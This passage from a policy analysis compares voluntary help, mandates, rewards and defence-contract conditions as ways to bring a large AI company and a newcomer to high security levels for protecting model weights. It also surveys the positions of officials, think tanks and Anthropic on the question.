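**Help alone** could start immediately. The larger company would probably welcome warnings about foreign spies and help with vetting, despite its worries about letting the NSA inside. But it could skip any measure that slowed its researchers, and it might stop at SL3. The newcomer would receive good advice but would still be $180 million short.

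With **a mandate alone**, the 18 months cannot begin until the rule is written. The Defense Department took more than six years to go from a critical audit to mandatory certification. TSA issued requirements within weeks of the Colonial attack because Congress had already given it the power to issue emergency directives. The larger company can pay for SL4 but may be unable to hire testers with experience of foreign intelligence services, so it could meet the standard only on paper. The newcomer would have to raise more money, sell itself to a larger company or stop training models that the law covers.

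**A mandate with optional help** solves the larger company's problem if the experts arrive in time. If the company asks for a government test in month 2 and the testers come in month 16, it has two months before the deadline to fix whatever they find. The law could extend the deadline only for measures that depend on the test, so that a late test would not excuse a company that still gives too many employees access to the model weights.

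The newcomer needs more than experts. If the government built a secure site for $300 million and five newcomers shared the cost, each would pay $60 million plus $30 million for its own operations, for a total of $90 million, which the newcomer can afford. However, an intruder who got into the shared site might reach five companies' models, so each company would still need its own isolated area and controls.

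With **a reward for meeting a standard**, the larger company compares its $600 million bill with the lawsuits that a safe harbour would prevent. If it expects those lawsuits to cost little, it can stay just below SL3 without breaking any rule. The newcomer cannot afford the standard, so its larger rival might gain legal protection on top of its other advantages. Rewards in stages would work better. A company that completed SL3 could get free government testing to help it reach SL4, then the safe harbour once it got there. The newcomer would still need money to meet the standard.

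**A contract condition** works only if the contracts are valuable enough. If defence work earns the larger company $200 million in profit over the 18 months, spending $600 million to keep it would make little sense unless the company expected much more work later. It could give up the contracts or, if the terms allowed, build a smaller SL4 system for the Pentagon's copy of the model and leave the commercial copy unchanged. The condition would not bind a newcomer without defence contracts. Checking compliance is also a weak point. When GAO examined the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, participants in all 12 focus groups described understaffing at a centre that the agency had set up partly to relieve its regional officials.

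With these numbers, only the mandate with optional help has a good chance of bringing both companies to SL4, and the newcomer gets there only because the help includes a shared site. But waiting for Congress to pass a law could use up most of the available time. Agencies could begin helping immediately, as long as the companies know that a mandate is coming and don't postpone expensive work until they see its terms.

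### Where experts, the administration and companies stand

Anne Neuberger, the former deputy national security adviser, wants to require the companies to do more because she thinks they already could. Brianna Rosen argues that they need classified threat assessments and specialised expertise from the government, as Gupta reports. A law could accommodate both views by requiring what companies can already do and offering help with the rest. Lawmakers would still have to decide what happens when a company misses a requirement because the government never provided that help.

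The Trump administration prefers voluntary arrangements, such as the June testing order and the September accord. Representative Andy Ogles, the Republican who chairs the House cybersecurity subcommittee, supported the order at a June hearing. He argued that the government cannot be the last to understand what frontier models can do. He also promised to watch how CISA carries out its part (Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*).

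Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, argues in Townhall that the accord is better than years of rulemaking by agencies that move far more slowly than AI, and that it sets safety standards without stopping American companies from keeping pace with China. Simon Mattias Koser, co-founder of the AI start-up Tzafon, says in R&D World (2026) that voluntary agreements are needed so that the government can at least measure AI's progress and risks.

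Thayer is right that rulemaking is slow. TSA proposed a permanent cybersecurity rule only in November 2024, according to GAO, more than three years after the Colonial attack, and in January 2026 it was still relying on temporary directives. But those directives show that a binding rule can come quickly if Congress has granted the power in advance. Congress could give an agency similar, time-limited emergency powers over the security of model weights. Koser's argument is sound, but it is about testing models, not guarding them.

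Anthropic has asked for government help more clearly than it has asked for compulsory security standards. In March 2025, its chief executive Dario Amodei said more government help against spies was very important, without specifying what kind. TechRider's *CEO-ul Anthropic susține că spioni din China încearcă să fure „secrete algoritmice”* reports that the company had recommended that the government work with AI companies on security, including through the intelligence agencies. According to Free Press Journal (2026), Anthropic said after the December 2026 ratings that it had invested significantly in protecting its weights, and again called for cooperation between governments and technology companies.

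Amodei has also supported a legal duty to disclose safety tests and plans for reducing risks. He said in 2025 that a federal standard would "codify what many major developers are already doing". Arnold calls this a reasonable compromise for the politics of the time but thinks it falls far short, because AI companies would keep operating like ordinary technology firms when the government should treat them as strategic national assets. His objection is convincing when it comes to theft, because disclosure alone doesn't secure the weights. It is also easy for leading companies to support a law that mostly requires what they already do.

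Companies sometimes support much stricter rules. The American Chemistry Council and another chemical industry body urged Congress to keep their security mandate, including its inspections. Murray says steady rules let plants plan their security budgets years ahead. The plants had also paid for much of the required security, and the mandate gave them access to the watchlist checks. AI companies might accept a mandate for similar reasons if its requirements were stable, applied equally to their rivals and came with help they could not buy.
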